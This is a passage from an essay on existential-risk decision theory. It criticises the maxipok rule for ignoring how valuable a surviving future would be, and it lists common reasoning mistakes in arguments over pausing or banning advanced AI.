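If only survival or maturity counts, the dictatorship is best. Maxipok rules it out because it has 56% less expected value than light regulation, which counts as an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold. Under maxipok, the best choice is then the strong world government, even though light regulation has the highest expected value. To choose correctly, we have to know how good the surviving future would be as well as how likely survival is.

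Defenders of maxipok could reply that futures worth 0.4 or 0.9 are unlikely, because the best use of resources may be more than a thousand times as good as almost any other use people are likely to choose. A future would then be nearly worthless unless people devoted its resources to that use. *Beyond Existential Risk* finds mixed evidence for such large differences in value. In one preliminary survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next most intense. But in informal polls, people have generally refused a 50% chance of death in return for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences.

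Even if the best use is that much better, a future in which people who favour it control 30% of space has roughly 30% of the possible value. Slightly increasing their share could be very important, even if doing so doesn't prevent an existential catastrophe. The paper therefore proposes a broader category of "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

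### Mistakes to look for

Critics of a pause may treat it as permanent stagnation. A ten-year pause wastes perhaps one part in a hundred million of the resources in space, whereas a civilization that stays prosperous but permanently stops advancing never uses them. The usual vocabulary makes the two easy to confuse. The EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* notes that writers often use the phrase for the loss from extinction, although Bostrom's paper of that name is about the loss from delay. A critic who thinks a particular pause would never end should explain what would keep people from ending it.

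People can also easily confuse the deaths of individuals with the death of humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. Bostrom responds that one could equally say everyone will die if nobody builds it. This is true of people alive today, but without superintelligence they would mostly die at different times and leave children behind. The comparison is fair if only the length of their lives matters, but not if it also matters whether anyone comes after them.

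People can also switch values partway through an argument. Someone might cite the 170,000 people who die every day to show that we must hurry, and then cite 10³⁴ years of future life to show how much is at stake. But if all those future years count, a small improvement in safety is worth a very long delay. Most of those years are irrelevant if only people now alive count. Someone who cares about both present people and future life has to decide how much weight to give each.

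Finally, people may compare a policy with an ideal future instead of with what would probably happen without it. If there was only a 10% chance of reaching a mature civilization without a ban, opponents can't count the full value of that civilization as lost. Supporters also can't assume that a world without advanced AI would be safe from pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids.
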